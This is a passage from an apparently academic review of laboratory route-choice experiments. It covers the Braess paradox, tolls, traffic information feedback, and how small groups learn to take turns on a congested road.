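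The researchers paid participants according to their results partly because a German toll-road company had told them that significantly fewer drivers used its road than it had expected from its surveys.

| People on the main road | Cost on the main road | Cost on the toll road, with toll | Total travel time | Total cost, with tolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 44 | 244 | 664 |
| 8 | 24 | 40 | 292 | 592 |
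| 12 (user equilibrium) | 36 | 36 | 468 | 648 |

Total travel time, not counting the toll, is lowest when four or five people take the main road. Without a toll, selfish drivers would split this way because each road's travel time is proportional to its traffic. The toll triples the equilibrium traffic on the main road and nearly doubles total travel time. Such a toll may help pay for a road, but it worsens the congestion that a congestion charge should reduce. In *Road Pricing and Access Burden Avoidance*, Pickhardt and Meinhold designed an experiment on a related danger, comparing no toll, a toll that triggers the Braess paradox, and the highest toll that doesn't.

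In the experiment by Knorr and colleagues, an average of 10.9 people took the main road in the first ten rounds and 11.6 in the last ten. The average moved towards the equilibrium of twelve and away from the number that minimises total cost, but traffic kept fluctuating. In the basic version, the standard deviation was 2.17, close to the 2.0 expected if everyone randomised as in the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

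The game Knorr and colleagues tested has an equilibrium, at which anyone who switched routes would be 1 or 3 units worse off. Their groups did not settle there within 50 rounds, but the equilibrium still predicted average traffic to within about one person. Knorr and colleagues therefore go too far when they doubt that a stable equilibrium exists and conclude that planning methods based on Wardrop's principles are insufficient.

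People who start near an even split and learn slowly would leave the main road with too few users. Consideration for others could also produce this shortfall, because when one of eleven people on the main road moves to the toll road, the other ten save 3 units each and the seven already on the toll road lose only 1 each. The growth in main-road traffic fits slow learning better.

Caution is another possible reason. In the basic version, the toll road cost 37.6 units on average and the main road 34.7, but the cost of the main road varied three times as much. Women took the toll road in 41 per cent of their choices and men in 34 per cent. Knorr and colleagues attribute this difference to women disliking risk more, but they did not measure anyone's attitude to risk. If they are right, a selfish person who pays extra for a predictable trip has the same effect on traffic as one who gives way to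 others.

In the other two versions, players could see how many people intended to take each road after making their own choice, and could then change it. This was free in one version and cost 6 units in the other. The standard deviation fell to 1.75 with free revision and 1.44 with paid revision, which an average of only 2.4 people bought per round. Knorr and colleagues conclude that such information helps most when few people have it. But the fees exceeded the savings from steadier traffic, so participants' costs over the whole session averaged about 1,818 units with paid revision, compared with 1,791 in the basic version. One person bought the information in 48 of the 50 rounds and had the highest costs in the study.

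### What tolls can reveal about motives

Corrective charges rely on people responding to them in their own interest, as Delaney (2009) points out. In Delaney's experiment on a shared resource that people can overuse, trained participants converged to the selfish prediction. The toll results also show people responding to private costs, but considerate people would respond to tolls too, because they also have to pay them.

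The bridge game can show how much consideration for other drivers would change bridge use. Suppose everyone gives a minute of someone else's delay a fraction *w* of the weight they give a minute of their own. The *Q*th driver to take the bridge saves 11 − *Q* minutes and delays *Q* − 1 others by a minute each. Without a toll, the driver's saving equals the weighted delay to others when *Q* = (11 + *w*)/(1 + *w*). A toll worth 6 minutes reduces the saving by that amount, so the two are equal when *Q* = (5 + *w*)/(1 + *w*).

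| Weight on others' delay | Bridge users without toll | Bridge users with toll | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.25 | 9 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Observed | 10.88 | 5.65 | 5.23 |

The traffic levels before and after the toll are more informative than the fall between them, because a toll reduces traffic whatever weight participants give to others' delays, and the observed fall would also fit a group with some concern for others. Before the toll, traffic was almost exactly what selfish players would produce. Afterwards it was above the selfish prediction, whereas concern for others would have pushed it below. It is therefore unlikely that all the participants gave others' delays substantial weight.

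Some players may have been altruists, however. The equilibrium without a toll has eleven people on the bridge and seven on the highway, so the totals would have been the same if seven of the 18 had always left the bridge to others and the remaining eleven had been selfish. The Braess game is a stricter test of selfishness because its equilibrium requires every player to take the link.

Considerate people may also have seen no point in leaving the bridge, because doing so shortens the others' trips only until someone from the highway takes their place. Even records of individual choices would not show who was being considerate, since a person who takes the highway every day might be generous, cautious or tired of switching.

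## What travellers are told: public, private and en-route information

Tolls and new roads change what a route costs, but experimenters can also keep costs fixed and change only what players know. This helps to distinguish between two explanations of why groups miss the best outcome. If players are willing to cooperate but need to see others doing the same, making everyone's choices public should help them cooperate. If each player only wants the cheapest route, the same information should help them find it sooner, which on a Braess network makes the whole group worse off.

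Gisches and Rapoport made this comparison on their six-route Braess network. On the smallest Braess network, a player who knows the cost formulas can use their own cost to work out everybody's choices, so private feedback would hide nothing. A network with more routes avoids this problem.

### Full or partial feedback on a Braess network

The smaller of the study's two networks has four separate routes for 18 players. Each route has one segment with a fixed cost of 130 and one whose cost rises with congestion, by 20 per user on two of the routes and by 10 per user on the other two. At equilibrium, three players take each of the more congestible routes, six take each of the others, and every trip costs 190.

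The larger network adds two free links. One joins the two segments whose cost rises by 20 with each user, creating a narrow new route, and the other joins the two whose cost rises by 10, creating a wide one. At equilibrium, six players take the narrow new route, twelve take the wide one, nobody takes an old route and every trip costs 240. The links do not reduce the lowest possible average cost, which is still 190, and the equilibrium cost is 26 per cent above it.

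Ten groups, totalling 180 students, played 60 rounds on the larger network and then 60 on the smaller one. After each round, players in five groups learned the number of users and the payoff on every route. Players in the other five learned only their own earnings and how many people had used their route. Everyone received 290 units a round minus the cost of the trip, so equilibrium earnings were 50 on the larger network and 100 on the smaller.

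| | Equilibrium | Public feedback | Private feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players on the narrow new route | 6 | 4.59 | 4.04 |
| Players on the wide new route | 12 | 9.45 | 9.06 |
| Players on the four old routes | 0 | 3.96 | 4.90 |
| Players on the old routes, last ten rounds | 0 | 2.20 | 3.12 |
| Earnings on the larger network | 50 | 56.6 | 62.9 |
| Earnings on the larger network, last ten rounds | 50 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
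| Earnings on the smaller network | 100 | 91.0 | 93.5 |

Groups given private feedback earned more than groups that could see everything, by 11.3 per cent on the larger network and 2.8 per cent on the smaller one. As in the other Braess experiments, the allowance magnifies these percentages. The average trip on the larger network cost 227 units with private feedback and 233 with public feedback, a difference of less than 3 per cent.

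Gisches and Rapoport tested the difference in earnings by comparing individuals instead of groups. The traffic figures for each group support their conclusion better. Four of the five public groups used the old routes less than any private group did, and a rank test on the ten groups gives a p-value of about 0.03.

Earnings on the larger network depend on average traffic and on how much it fluctuates. If traffic had stayed at its average every round, the private groups would have earned about 75 units and the public groups about 71. The private groups' slower move to the new routes therefore accounts for about two thirds of their advantage, and their steadier traffic accounts for the rest.

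Neither kind of feedback led to lasting cooperation. Average earnings in the private groups fell from 70 in rounds 11 to 20 to 55 in the last ten rounds. A group that ignored the links and spread out evenly could have earned an average of 100. Even the earlier average of 70 isn't evidence of cooperation, because 18 people choosing at random among the six routes would also have earned 70 on average.

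Earnings in the last ten rounds also make the groups look closer to equilibrium than their traffic was. Two or three players in each group were still using the old routes, and without fluctuation the groups would have earned about 62 and 67 units. The groups gained from incomplete convergence but lost much of that gain because they failed to coordinate.

### Were the remaining players sending a signal?

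Gisches and Rapoport suggest that the minority who kept using the old routes were signalling to the others. If so, those routes should have been more popular with public feedback, because a signal is useful only if others can see it. With private feedback, a player who leaves the wide new route just drops out of the count shown to its remaining users. But the private groups used the old routes more, both over all 60 rounds and in the last ten. They could have done so because they learned more slowly, so a little signalling in the public groups remains possible.

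The individual records make persistent signalling even less likely. In the last ten rounds, the 90 players with public feedback chose an old route 110 times in total. Thirty of them did so at least three times each and another 17 at least once, which accounts for at least 107 of those choices. If the published counts are right, almost all of the 30 used an old route exactly three times, and nobody used one in more than six of the ten rounds.

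Taking an old route three times in ten looks more like checking whether it had improved than trying to lead by example. Someone trying to lead by example would presumably have done so more consistently, especially as the sacrifice was small. At equilibrium, a player who returned to an old route would have lost 250 units instead of 240 and saved the others 100 or 110 between them.

### Why full feedback brings the bad equilibrium sooner

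A player with public feedback can learn about a route without taking it. Gisches and Rapoport used Camerer and Ho's experience-weighted attraction learning model to show how this could explain their results. The model gives each route a score. After every round, the chosen route's score changes by its payoff minus the equilibrium payoff. With public feedback, the score of every other route also changes, by half the corresponding difference. Each extra unit of score raises the odds of choosing a route by about half a per cent.

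Suppose nine players take each of the new routes. Those on the narrow one pay 360 and end up with a loss of 70 units, which is 120 below the equilibrium payoff, so their odds of taking it again fall by 45 per cent. A player with private feedback learns only this, and would have to try the wide route to find out what it pays. With public feedback, the player also sees that joining the wide route would have cost 200 and paid 90, which is 40 above the equilibrium payoff. Half of that advantage goes into the wide route's score and raises the odds of choosing it by about 11 per cent.

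Like the real groups, the simulated groups approach equilibrium with both kinds of feedback, and faster when the feedback is public. However, the model is helped by using the equilibrium payoff, which the participants did not know, as its standard for a good result, and by taking its starting scores from their actual first-round choices. It shows that learning from one's own possible earnings can produce the pattern, but not that people learned in exactly this way.

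On the smaller network, average traffic was close to equilibrium from the first few rounds in both conditions, so players had little left to learn about which routes were best. Fluctuation explains the shortfall in earnings, which was 9.0 units per person per round in the public groups and 6.5 in the private ones. Both losses are smaller than the 13.3 units expected if everyone had randomised as in the symmetric mixed equilibrium. In Bonn, by contrast, full feedback had slightly reduced fluctuation. The difference may arise because people who can compare four routes have more opportunities to switch to the one that was cheapest in the previous round, but Gisches and Rapoport did not test this.

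### Seeing the traffic ahead

In the experiments so far, players received feedback only after a trip and could use it only to plan the next one. Navigation systems also tell drivers about traffic while they are travelling. Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2014), in *Route vs. Segment*, tested such en-route information on a network with eight routes and twelve congestible segments. Each route had three segments, and many routes had one or two segments in common.

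Five groups of 18 students chose a whole route at the start of each of 50 rounds. Five other groups chose one segment at a time, and before each new choice they learned how many players had reached each junction. After each round, everyone learned how many players had used each route and segment, and what each had cost.

Both versions have the same equilibrium traffic, with a cost of 100 for everyone. About 3.3 billion assignments of the 18 players to routes produce it, so players who cannot talk to each other will find it hard to coordinate. The experiment tests coordination and can reveal almost nothing about selfishness, because the total cost at equilibrium is 1,800, only 1.5 per cent above the system optimum of 1,774.

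| | Equilibrium | Whole route in advance | Segment by segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost per round | 1,800 | 2,037.8 | 2,001.2 |
| Players on the most popular route | 8 | 7.55 | 7.69 |
| Players on the two routes that are empty at equilibrium | 0 | 1.37 | 0.65 |
| Route changes per player in 50 rounds | | 28.5 | 24.4 |

Average traffic was close to equilibrium both with and without en-route information, and Mak and colleagues conclude that the information made no significant difference to it. Players did use the information, since their choice at each junction depended on how many others had arrived there. Those who chose segment by segment changed routes less often between rounds and took the two worst routes about half as often.

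En-route information reduced the average trip only slightly, from about 113 units to 111, and Mak and colleagues do not report whether the reduction was statistically significant. Even with the information, total cost was 11 per cent above equilibrium. Fluctuation and stray choices therefore added far more to these groups' total cost than selfishness could have, as in Bonn.

Mak and colleagues explain the route changes with a model of regret and inertia. A player compares the cost of the route just taken with what each of the other seven would have cost. A route that would have cost less becomes more attractive, and this gain is larger than the loss for a route that would have cost more by the same amount. Inertia adds a bonus for the current route. When all eight routes cost the same, the fitted bonus makes players who choose in advance 5.1 times as likely to pick the current route as any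 single alternative. They therefore stay with probability 5.1/(5.1 + 7), or 42 per cent, and switch 58 per cent of the time. For players with en-route information, the ratio is 7.1, and they switch about 50 per cent of the time. The observed switching rates were also 58 and 50 per cent.

Players may show greater inertia because they can respond to a crowded road during the trip and so have less reason to change their plan the next day. Mak and colleagues suggest that their result may help explain why travellers are unwilling to pay much for real-time information. That explanation applies only to regular commuters who already know the usual traffic, because the experiment had no accidents, roadworks or bad weather to report.

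### A warning that makes the average trip slower

Wijayaratna and colleagues did include such disruptions and found that warning travellers about them could raise the average cost of travel. They based this paradox on a Braess network with an unreliable link.

Twelve players travel from A to D through either B or C. The segments from A to C and from B to D cost each player one unit for every player using them, and those from A to B and from C to D always cost 10. A link from C to B usually costs 1, but on one day in five an incident raises its cost to 20.

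With six players on each main route and nobody on the link, each trip costs 16 and the total is 192. This is the system optimum even when the link is clear, because one player using it would raise the total to 196.

Selfish players also stay off the link if they have to choose a whole route before setting out. The link costs 4.8 units on average, so switching to it from the route through C would raise a player's expected cost from 16 units to 6 + 4.8 + 7 = 17.8. The risk of an incident has the same effect as a toll and makes the user equilibrium coincide with the system optimum.

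Telling players at C whether the link is clear removes this deterrent. On a clear day, the first player to use it has a trip of 6 + 1 + 7 = 14 units instead of 16, and on a bad day players can continue straight to D. The prospect of using the link also attracts more players to C. At the new equilibrium, eight of the twelve go to C every day, and five of them use the link when it is clear. A trip averages 18 units and the total for all players averages 216, which is 12.5 per cent more than without the information.

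Twelve groups each played 20 rounds with the information and 20 without it, and six of the groups had the information first. The table's observed totals for clear days and incident days use the average number of people on each route, so they leave out the effect of fluctuations around that average, which adds 3 or 4 units.

| Total cost for the group | Predicted, no information | Predicted, with information | Observed, no information | Observed, with information |
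|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 192 | 220 | about 198 | about 219 |
| Incident day | 192 | 200 | about 243 | about 201 |
| Average, including fluctuation | 192 | 216 | 210.6 | 219.2 |

Information raised the average cost in 11 of the 12 groups. The average increase was 8.5 units, or 4 per cent, about a third of the predicted 24 units. With information, the groups behaved almost exactly as predicted. On clear days, an average of 4.8 players used the link, compared with five at equilibrium and none at the optimum. Without information, they did worse than predicted because an average of 1.8 players took the risky link even though its expected cost was higher.

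Information helped on incident days because of those gamblers. In theory, it should have made even those days slightly worse, because too many players are at C when the incident occurs. In practice, it kept players off a link that cost 20 units and saved the group about 40. The entire benefit came from preventing mistakes that players at equilibrium would not have made.

By the last three rounds, the uninformed groups had improved to an average of 194.8 units, while the informed groups averaged 219.3. The difference is close to the predicted 24, which suggests that experience strengthens the paradox. But three rounds is a small sample, and incidents raised the uninformed groups' average so much that having none by chance could have lowered it considerably.

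Information also made costs more predictable. The standard deviation of the group's total cost fell from 24.9 to 15.5. A commuter who has to be on time might accept a slightly longer average journey in return for that predictability, but the participants earned nothing for reliability.

Results differ on other networks. In Lu, Gao and Ben-Elia's *Information impacts on route choice and learning behavior in a congested network*, participants chose among three routes, one of which could have an incident. According to Wijayaratna and colleagues, en-route information made travel times shorter and more reliable, but the benefit was smaller when participants also learned afterwards how long the other routes would have taken. Public feedback on the Braess network, which also told participants about routes they had not taken, did not help the group either.

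Information before departure can also help or harm. In *Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions* (2014), participants chose between two congestible roads whose conditions varied. According to Wijayaratna and colleagues' summary, information about the day's conditions raised travel costs when both roads were always good or bad together, and lowered them when the roads' conditions were unrelated. When conditions are unrelated, informed drivers can avoid a bad road if the other is good, an option they lack when both roads are always bad together.

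*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu et al., 2016) models drivers who know about different sets of roads. Learning about more roads can make drivers worse off, but the worst-case inefficiency in this model is no greater than in an ordinary Wardrop equilibrium, where everyone has the same information.

### When everyone reacts to the same report

In the incident experiment, information led players to a worse equilibrium. Information can also do harm when the equilibrium is the best possible outcome, if too many people respond to the same news. Noussair and Qiao studied this problem in *Congestion Information and Efficiency* (*Management Science*, 2026) by varying how many people received traffic reports.

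Six drivers chose between two roads for 40 rounds. A trip on road *a* cost one point per user and a trip on road *b* cost two points per user. With four drivers on *a* and two on *b*, everyone pays 4, and this is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum. If *a* also stands for the number of drivers on that road, the average cost is

4 + (*a* − 4)²/2.

Every departure from the four–two split therefore makes the average trip more expensive, whether too many drivers are on road *a* or too few.

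After each round, informed drivers learned how many people had used each road, while uninformed drivers learned only their own earnings, which were a random amount between 6 and 16 points, minus the cost of the trip. The random amount made it hard to tell from their earnings how crowded even their own road had been. Uninformed drivers therefore had less information than the private groups in Bonn or on the Braess network.

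Each of 48 groups of six drivers played three blocks of 40 rounds, one with nobody informed, one with three drivers informed and one with all six informed, in varying orders. The table, from Noussair and Qiao's (2025) *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency*, uses only each group's first two blocks, which gives 32 groups per condition.

| | Nobody informed | Three informed | All six informed |
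|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, first ten rounds | 4.60 | 4.57 | 4.72 |
| Average cost, last ten rounds | 4.56 | 4.44 | 4.34 |
| Average cost, all 40 rounds | 4.58 | 4.52 | 4.51 |
| Standard deviation of traffic on road *a*, first ten rounds | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Standard deviation of traffic on road *a*, last ten rounds | 1.05 | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Compared with informing nobody, informing everybody made trips 2.6 per cent more expensive in the first ten rounds and 4.8 per cent cheaper in the last ten. Both differences are statistically significant. Over all 40 rounds they nearly cancel out, and the remaining saving of 1.5 per cent could be due to chance.

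The late benefit looks larger as a share of what the groups could have saved. In the last ten rounds, costs exceeded the equilibrium cost by 0.56 points in uninformed groups and 0.34 points in fully informed groups, so information eliminated about 40 per cent of the excess. The effect was clear in the 36 groups in China but much smaller and not statistically significant in the 12 American groups.

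Average traffic on road *a* was close to four in every condition, so fluctuation accounts for almost all the excess cost. Information first increased the fluctuation slightly and later reduced it. Noussair and Qiao found that the data were best fitted by models in which a simulated driver recalls a few past rounds at random and picks the road that would have been cheaper in them. The best-fitting versions sample no more than two to four rounds.

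Such a model can explain both the bad start and the later improvement:

1. Suppose three drivers take each road in the first round. Those on road *a* pay 3, and those on road *b* pay 6 but would have paid 4 on road *a*.
2. Fully informed drivers have only this round to recall, and it favours road *a* for all of them. In the second round, all six take road *a* and pay 6.
3. Their experience now includes one round that favours road *a* and one that favours road *b*. Different drivers recall different rounds, so they no longer all move together.

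As the record grows longer, the informed drivers' samples differ more, and each road's share of the traffic becomes steadier. Uninformed drivers avoid the rush in the second round because they know nothing about the road they did not take. But they learn less from every later round, since they have to rely on their own trips. The random part of their earnings can make a quiet road look bad or a crowded one look good.

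Information was most useful for helping groups recognise a good split and keep to it. In the last ten rounds of the first block, fully informed groups were at the exact four–two split in two successive rounds 38 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for uninformed groups.

Overreaction probably explains only part of the early losses. In the 2025 working paper on the same experiment, Noussair and Qiao report that the amount of information only mildly affected how often groups over- or underreacted to a difference in cost. Small-sample models are consistent with this, because the simulated drivers do not adjust step by step to the latest traffic.

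Informing only half the drivers, so that fewer would respond to each report, avoided the early loss but brought a smaller late benefit. The average cost over the 40 rounds was almost the same as with everyone informed. In the last ten rounds, over all three blocks, the informed drivers in these mixed groups had an average cost of 4.37 points, compared with 4.48 for the uninformed drivers. Both kinds of learning model that Noussair and Qiao simulated had predicted that the informed drivers would have the higher cost.

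Groups could also keep some of the benefit after the reports stopped. Trips cost an average of 4.59 points when the block without information came first and 4.57 when it came second. The average was 4.38 when that block came third, after the group had played with three drivers informed and with all six informed.

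## Small groups that learn to take turns: the Dresden experiments

In the Braess experiments, no group of 18 or 20 avoided the link for long. Gisches and Rapoport suspected that such groups were too large to cooperate. In *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns* (2005), Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues at Dresden University of Technology reduced the route-choice game to two or four players and ran it for 300 rounds. Most of their pairs learned to take turns on the faster road. This is the main evidence that travellers can reach the system optimum without tolls or instructions. *Alternating cooperation strategies in a Route Choice Game* (Stark, Helbing and colleagues, 2008) gives more detail on the four-person games.

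### Two drivers and a freeway

In the two-person game, each player chooses a freeway or a side road and earns the following points.

| Player's own choice | Other player takes the freeway | Other player takes the side road |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0 | 300 |
| Side road | −100 | −200 |

A player earns 100 points more on the freeway than on the side road if the other player is on the freeway, and 500 more if the other player is on the side road, so the freeway is the dominant choice in a single round. At the user equilibrium, both players take the freeway and earn nothing. At the system optimum, one takes the freeway and gains 300 points while the other takes the side road and loses 100, for a combined total of 200.

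No outcome of a single round gives both players more than 0, so both can gain only over several rounds. If they swap roads every round, each alternately earns 300 and loses 100, an average of 100 per round. Stark (2010), in *Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation*, puts the game in a small class where a group does best if only some of its members give way at any one time. Game theorists had almost completely neglected it, partly because one round of it looks trivial.

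As in the ten-driver example, even selfish players can keep taking turns if cheating would end the arrangement for good. Here that threat is enough to deter cheating if the chance of another round is at least one in three after every round.

High earnings are also much harder to reach by chance here than in the Braess game, where 18 people choosing at random would do nearly as well as perfect cooperators. Two players who each tossed a coin would average 0. If they chose independently with the best possible odds, taking the freeway three times in four, they would average 25, so a pair who both earn close to 100 must be coordinating.

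### From the freeway to taking turns

Twenty-four pairs played this game. After each round, players learned their own payoff and could work out from it what the other had done, because all four payoffs are different.

Play began near the user equilibrium, with the most common individual average close to 0 points over the first 50 rounds. This rose to 100 points between rounds 250 and 300. Lasting turn-taking emerged in 17 of the 24 pairs. Each pair is an independent observation, so the sample is larger than in most route-choice experiments, but the result is still compatible with a true rate of lasting turn-taking anywhere from about 50 to 85 per cent.

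In the pair that Helbing and colleagues present as typical, steady alternation began only after about 220 rounds. The average earnings of all 48 players, 64 points a round, suggest that many pairs started sooner. If the seven unsuccessful pairs earned about 0, the other 17 must have averaged about 90, which they could not have done if they had all started so late. Most successful pairs swapped roads every round, but three took longer turns.

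### Offers, punishment and reluctance to switch

Two players on the freeway can start taking turns only if one of them first accepts a loss. Helbing and colleagues call this an offer, whether the player intends it or is just trying something out. A successful offer works like this:

1. Both players are on the freeway and earn 0.
2. Player A moves to the side road and loses 100, while player B, alone on the freeway, earns 300.
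3. A returns to the freeway and B moves to the side road. Now A earns 300 and B loses 100, so each has gained 200 over the two rounds.

If B stays on the freeway in the third step, both earn 0 again and A is 100 points worse off for having tried. Both players may also make the offer at the same time, in which case they both move to the side road and lose 200 each. If they then keep switching roads together, they average −100, which is worse than if they had stayed on the freeway.

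Players can still be tempted to cheat after turn-taking has begun. A player who stays on the freeway while the other keeps alternating averages 150 points, and the other averages −50. In one pair, a player did this for a while and the partner carried on alternating. A partner can punish this by staying on the freeway too, which holds the cheat to 0 points. Helbing and colleagues believe that punishment helped to establish turn-taking, but they did not compare games with and without it.

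Many early exchanges broke down. Helbing and colleagues call two successive rounds in which the players split up and then swap roads a cooperative episode. In the 17 successful pairs, they describe the share that had settled into lasting cooperation after *n* earlier episodes by the curve

*F*(*n*) = 1 / (1 + 3.4e^(−0.17*n*)).

By this curve, about a quarter of these pairs continued from their first episode, half had settled after seven, and nine tenths after twenty.

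Pairs failed mainly because at least one player hardly ever switched. Such a player made few offers and seldom returned one, which discouraged the partner from making more. The Bonn researchers' distinction between direct and contrary responders barely helped predict which pairs would succeed. How often players changed road after a round in which both had earned 0 was a much better predictor. This is partly true by definition, since nobody can make an offer without leaving the freeway.

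In Bonn, people who stuck to one road tended to earn more. Helbing and colleagues point out that sticking to one road is good advice only where the user equilibrium is also the system optimum, or nearly so. In their game, a stubborn player may still earn more than their partner, as one did in the unsuccessful pair they illustrate, but both miss most of the 100 points a round they could have earned.

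### How long chance takes to produce a first exchange

Players who don't set out to take turns have to discover the idea by chance. Helbing and colleagues calculated how long that should take for *N* players when the system optimum puts half of them on each road.

Let *r* be the share of rounds after which a given player changes road. For a cooperative episode, all *N* players have to change at once, half of them in each direction. If they move independently, the probability that all of them change is the product of their switching rates. Over a long stretch, each player moves from the freeway to the side road about as often as back, so each of the 2^*N* combinations of directions is equally likely. The number of combinations with exactly half the players going each way is *N*!/((*N*/2)!)². The expected wait, in rounds, is one divided by the probability of an episode:

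*T* = 2^*N* × ((*N*/2)!)² / *N*! ÷ (*r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*_*N*).

For two players who each switch half the time, the wait is *T* = 4 × 1/2 ÷ 1/4 = 8 rounds. It grows very fast with the number of players.

| Players | Expected wait if each switches half the time | Expected wait if each switches a quarter of the time | Chance of an even split in any one round, by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 rounds | 32 rounds | 50% |
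| 4 | 43 rounds | 683 rounds | 38% |
| 8 | 936 rounds | 240,000 rounds | 27% |
| 18 | 1.4 million rounds | 370 billion rounds | 19% |

The 18 Bonn participants changed road about a quarter of the time. Even if its members changed half the time, a group of 18 playing once a day would wait almost 3,900 years for its first complete exchange.

Helbing and colleagues report that the formula fits their results for pairs well. They took the switching rates from the same games, in the rounds before lasting cooperation began, so the comparison is more a test of whether players switch independently than of how well the formula forecasts. For larger groups, they report only that cooperation took longer with four players than with two.

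The formula also covers only one way of taking turns, in which everyone changes roads at once. A large group quite often reaches the even split by chance, as the last column of the table shows, but its members almost never all change roads together afterward. A group of 18 can instead stay at the optimum if one person from each road swaps places every day, and over time everyone can have an equal share of the freeway. The figure of 1.4 million rounds is therefore not a lower limit on how long 18 people need to start cooperating. Gradual rotation is also difficult, though, because the players would have to agree without talking on whose turn it is.

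### Four players, with and without experience

Players in the four-person game face the same temptation as in the two-person game. At the optimum, a player on the side road loses 100 points and could earn 0 by moving to the freeway.

| Players on the freeway | Payoff on the freeway | Payoff on the side road | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | −200 | 0 |
| 2 (system optimum) | 300 | −100 | 100 |
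| 3 (user equilibrium) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −300 | | −300 |

The freeway is no longer dominant, because a player does better on the side road when the other three all take the freeway. Players can also no longer see who took which road. They can work out from their payoff only how many people took each one, so they cannot punish a cheat without also punishing the others, as in the Braess groups.

After the two-person games, Stark and colleagues merged the 24 pairs into twelve groups of four. They sorted these groups by how many members had already achieved lasting turn-taking.

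| Members who had taken turns before | Groups | Groups that took turns again | Average points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 76.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −18.6 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | −35.2 |

If earlier success made no difference, there would be a 1 in 792 chance that the seven groups that cooperated were exactly the seven with four experienced members. These groups cooperated quickly, and players often kept the rhythm they had used in their pairs. In other Dresden sessions, groups of four newcomers rarely cooperated within 300 rounds.

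Stark and colleagues conclude that inventing and coordinating a turn-taking pattern may be a bigger obstacle than willingness to cooperate. The result fits this, but the experimenters did not control who gained experience. People who had succeeded in pairs may have been more patient, quicker to understand the game or more willing to switch, and any of these traits would also have helped in a group of four. To separate the effect of experience from that of these traits, researchers would have to teach turn-taking to a randomly chosen half of the participants.

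The three mixed groups failed even though half their members knew what to do, and the payoffs help explain why. Suppose the two experienced players take turns on the freeway while the two newcomers always use it. Three people then use the freeway in every round and everybody earns 0, so the turn-taking looks just like the user equilibrium. If both experienced players move to the side road, they lose 100 each while the newcomers collect 300 and have no reason to change. Teaching is easier in a two-person game, where an offer is visible and is rewarded as soon as the partner returns it. Sibly, Tisdell and Evans (2015) report in *Turn-Taking in Finitely Repeated Symmetric Games* that Cason, Lau and Mui found experienced players in two-person games more likely to teach turn-taking to beginners.

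Groups of three can take turns without earlier practice if they can see one another's moves. Riyanto and Roy (2017), in *It's Your Turn*, had trios play 30 rounds of a game in which either one or two members had to pay for something that benefited all three. Perfect turn-taking emerged in 9 of 13 groups when one contributor was enough and in 8 of 13 when two were necessary, provided that contributing cost everyone the same. (Riyanto and Roy call theirs the first study of turn-taking among more than two players, which overlooks the Dresden groups of four.)

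Two features made their game easier than the Dresden one. Players had a minute to act in each round and saw at once when somebody else contributed, so they seldom made too many or too few contributions. And once exactly enough people had contributed, none of them would have gained by keeping their money, because they would have lost the benefit. A Dresden player on the side road, by contrast, always had a reason to regret being there. The trios therefore show that three strangers can coordinate a rota, but provide little evidence about whether they would keep to it when they could gain by breaking it.

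*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) presents a model of repeated play in which cooperation becomes riskier as the group grows, because players are uncertain about what the others will do. This would make large groups less cooperative even if everyone had already thought of taking turns, whereas the Dresden formula covers only the time needed to discover turn-taking.

### How spontaneous was the cooperation?

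The Dresden participants read in their instructions that an even split between the freeway and the side road gave the highest average payoff, 100 points, but that those on the freeway would then profit at the expense of those on the side road. The instructions added that every participant could still average 100 points. Participants could work out from this that they had to take turns.

Helbing and colleagues also told participants that they could reach this average "with variable, situation-dependent decisions". This hint raised the average switching rate by 75 per cent compared with control sessions. If every player switches 1.75 times as often, the formula implies about three times as many chance exchanges in a pair and more than nine times as many in a group of four. The success rate of 17 in 24 would therefore probably have been lower without the hint. Even with it, many players seem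 to have found the pattern only by trial and error.

A hundred points were worth one euro cent, so players who took turns perfectly for 300 rounds would each have earned only 3 euros more than at the user equilibrium. Because an offer cost one cent, players could experiment almost for free. This encourages the switching that cooperation needs, but players also had little to gain from cooperating.

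Two experiments elsewhere suggest that neither the hint nor the low stakes fully explains the result. Sibly and colleagues at the University of Tasmania used payoffs ranked in the same order as the Dresden ones. Each player earned 11 if both insisted on the better role. If only one gave way, that player earned 10 and the other earned 20 in the low-conflict version, compared with 1 and 29 in the high-conflict version. Taking turns therefore averaged 15 in both versions.

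Sixteen pairs played each version for 30 rounds without communicating. Turn-taking emerged in 11 pairs in the low-conflict version and 9 in the high-conflict version, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sibly and colleagues counted four successive swaps as turn-taking, which does not require cooperation to last, but pairs that started usually continued until the last or second-to-last round. When players could chat, all 32 pairs took turns.

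Kaplan and Ruffle (2011), in *Which Way to Cooperate*, paid more for each decision than the Dresden experiments did. In each of 80 rounds, both players in a pair drew a new private value for entering. Entering was always the dominant choice, but if both entered, each earned only a third of what they would have earned by entering alone. When the values ranged from 101 to 105, alternation best described 64 to 73 per cent of players, depending on what they learned about each other's values. Staying out while the partner entered cost a player roughly 15 US cents, many times the price of an offer in Dresden.

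When values ranged from 1 to 5, only three of 62 pairs alternated. Most players instead entered when their value was high and stayed out when it was low. This matters for applying the Dresden result to traffic because a commuter's hurry varies from day to day. People who wanted to share a fast road might give way on mornings when they had time to spare, rather than every second morning. The Dresden experiments could not show this kind of cooperation because their payoffs were the same in every round.

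### Do people who take turns care about each other?

Both players benefit from turn-taking in the long run, so it doesn't show that either is unselfish. Helbing and colleagues illustrate this with a learning model whose simulated players consider only their own earnings. For each situation, such as being alone on the freeway, a player has a rule to stay or to change. When the situation recurs, the player reverses the rule if average earnings since the situation last occurred are lower than average earnings over the latest two rounds. Players also reverse rules at random, with a probability that is about 8 per cent when they earn 0 and falls as their earnings approach 100.

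Simulated pairs start on the freeway and learn to alternate, much as the real pairs did. Without the random reversals, they never cooperate. Experimentation in the model dies out at exactly the payoff that turn-taking brings, so the target is in effect built in. But the real participants also knew that a payoff of 100 was possible.

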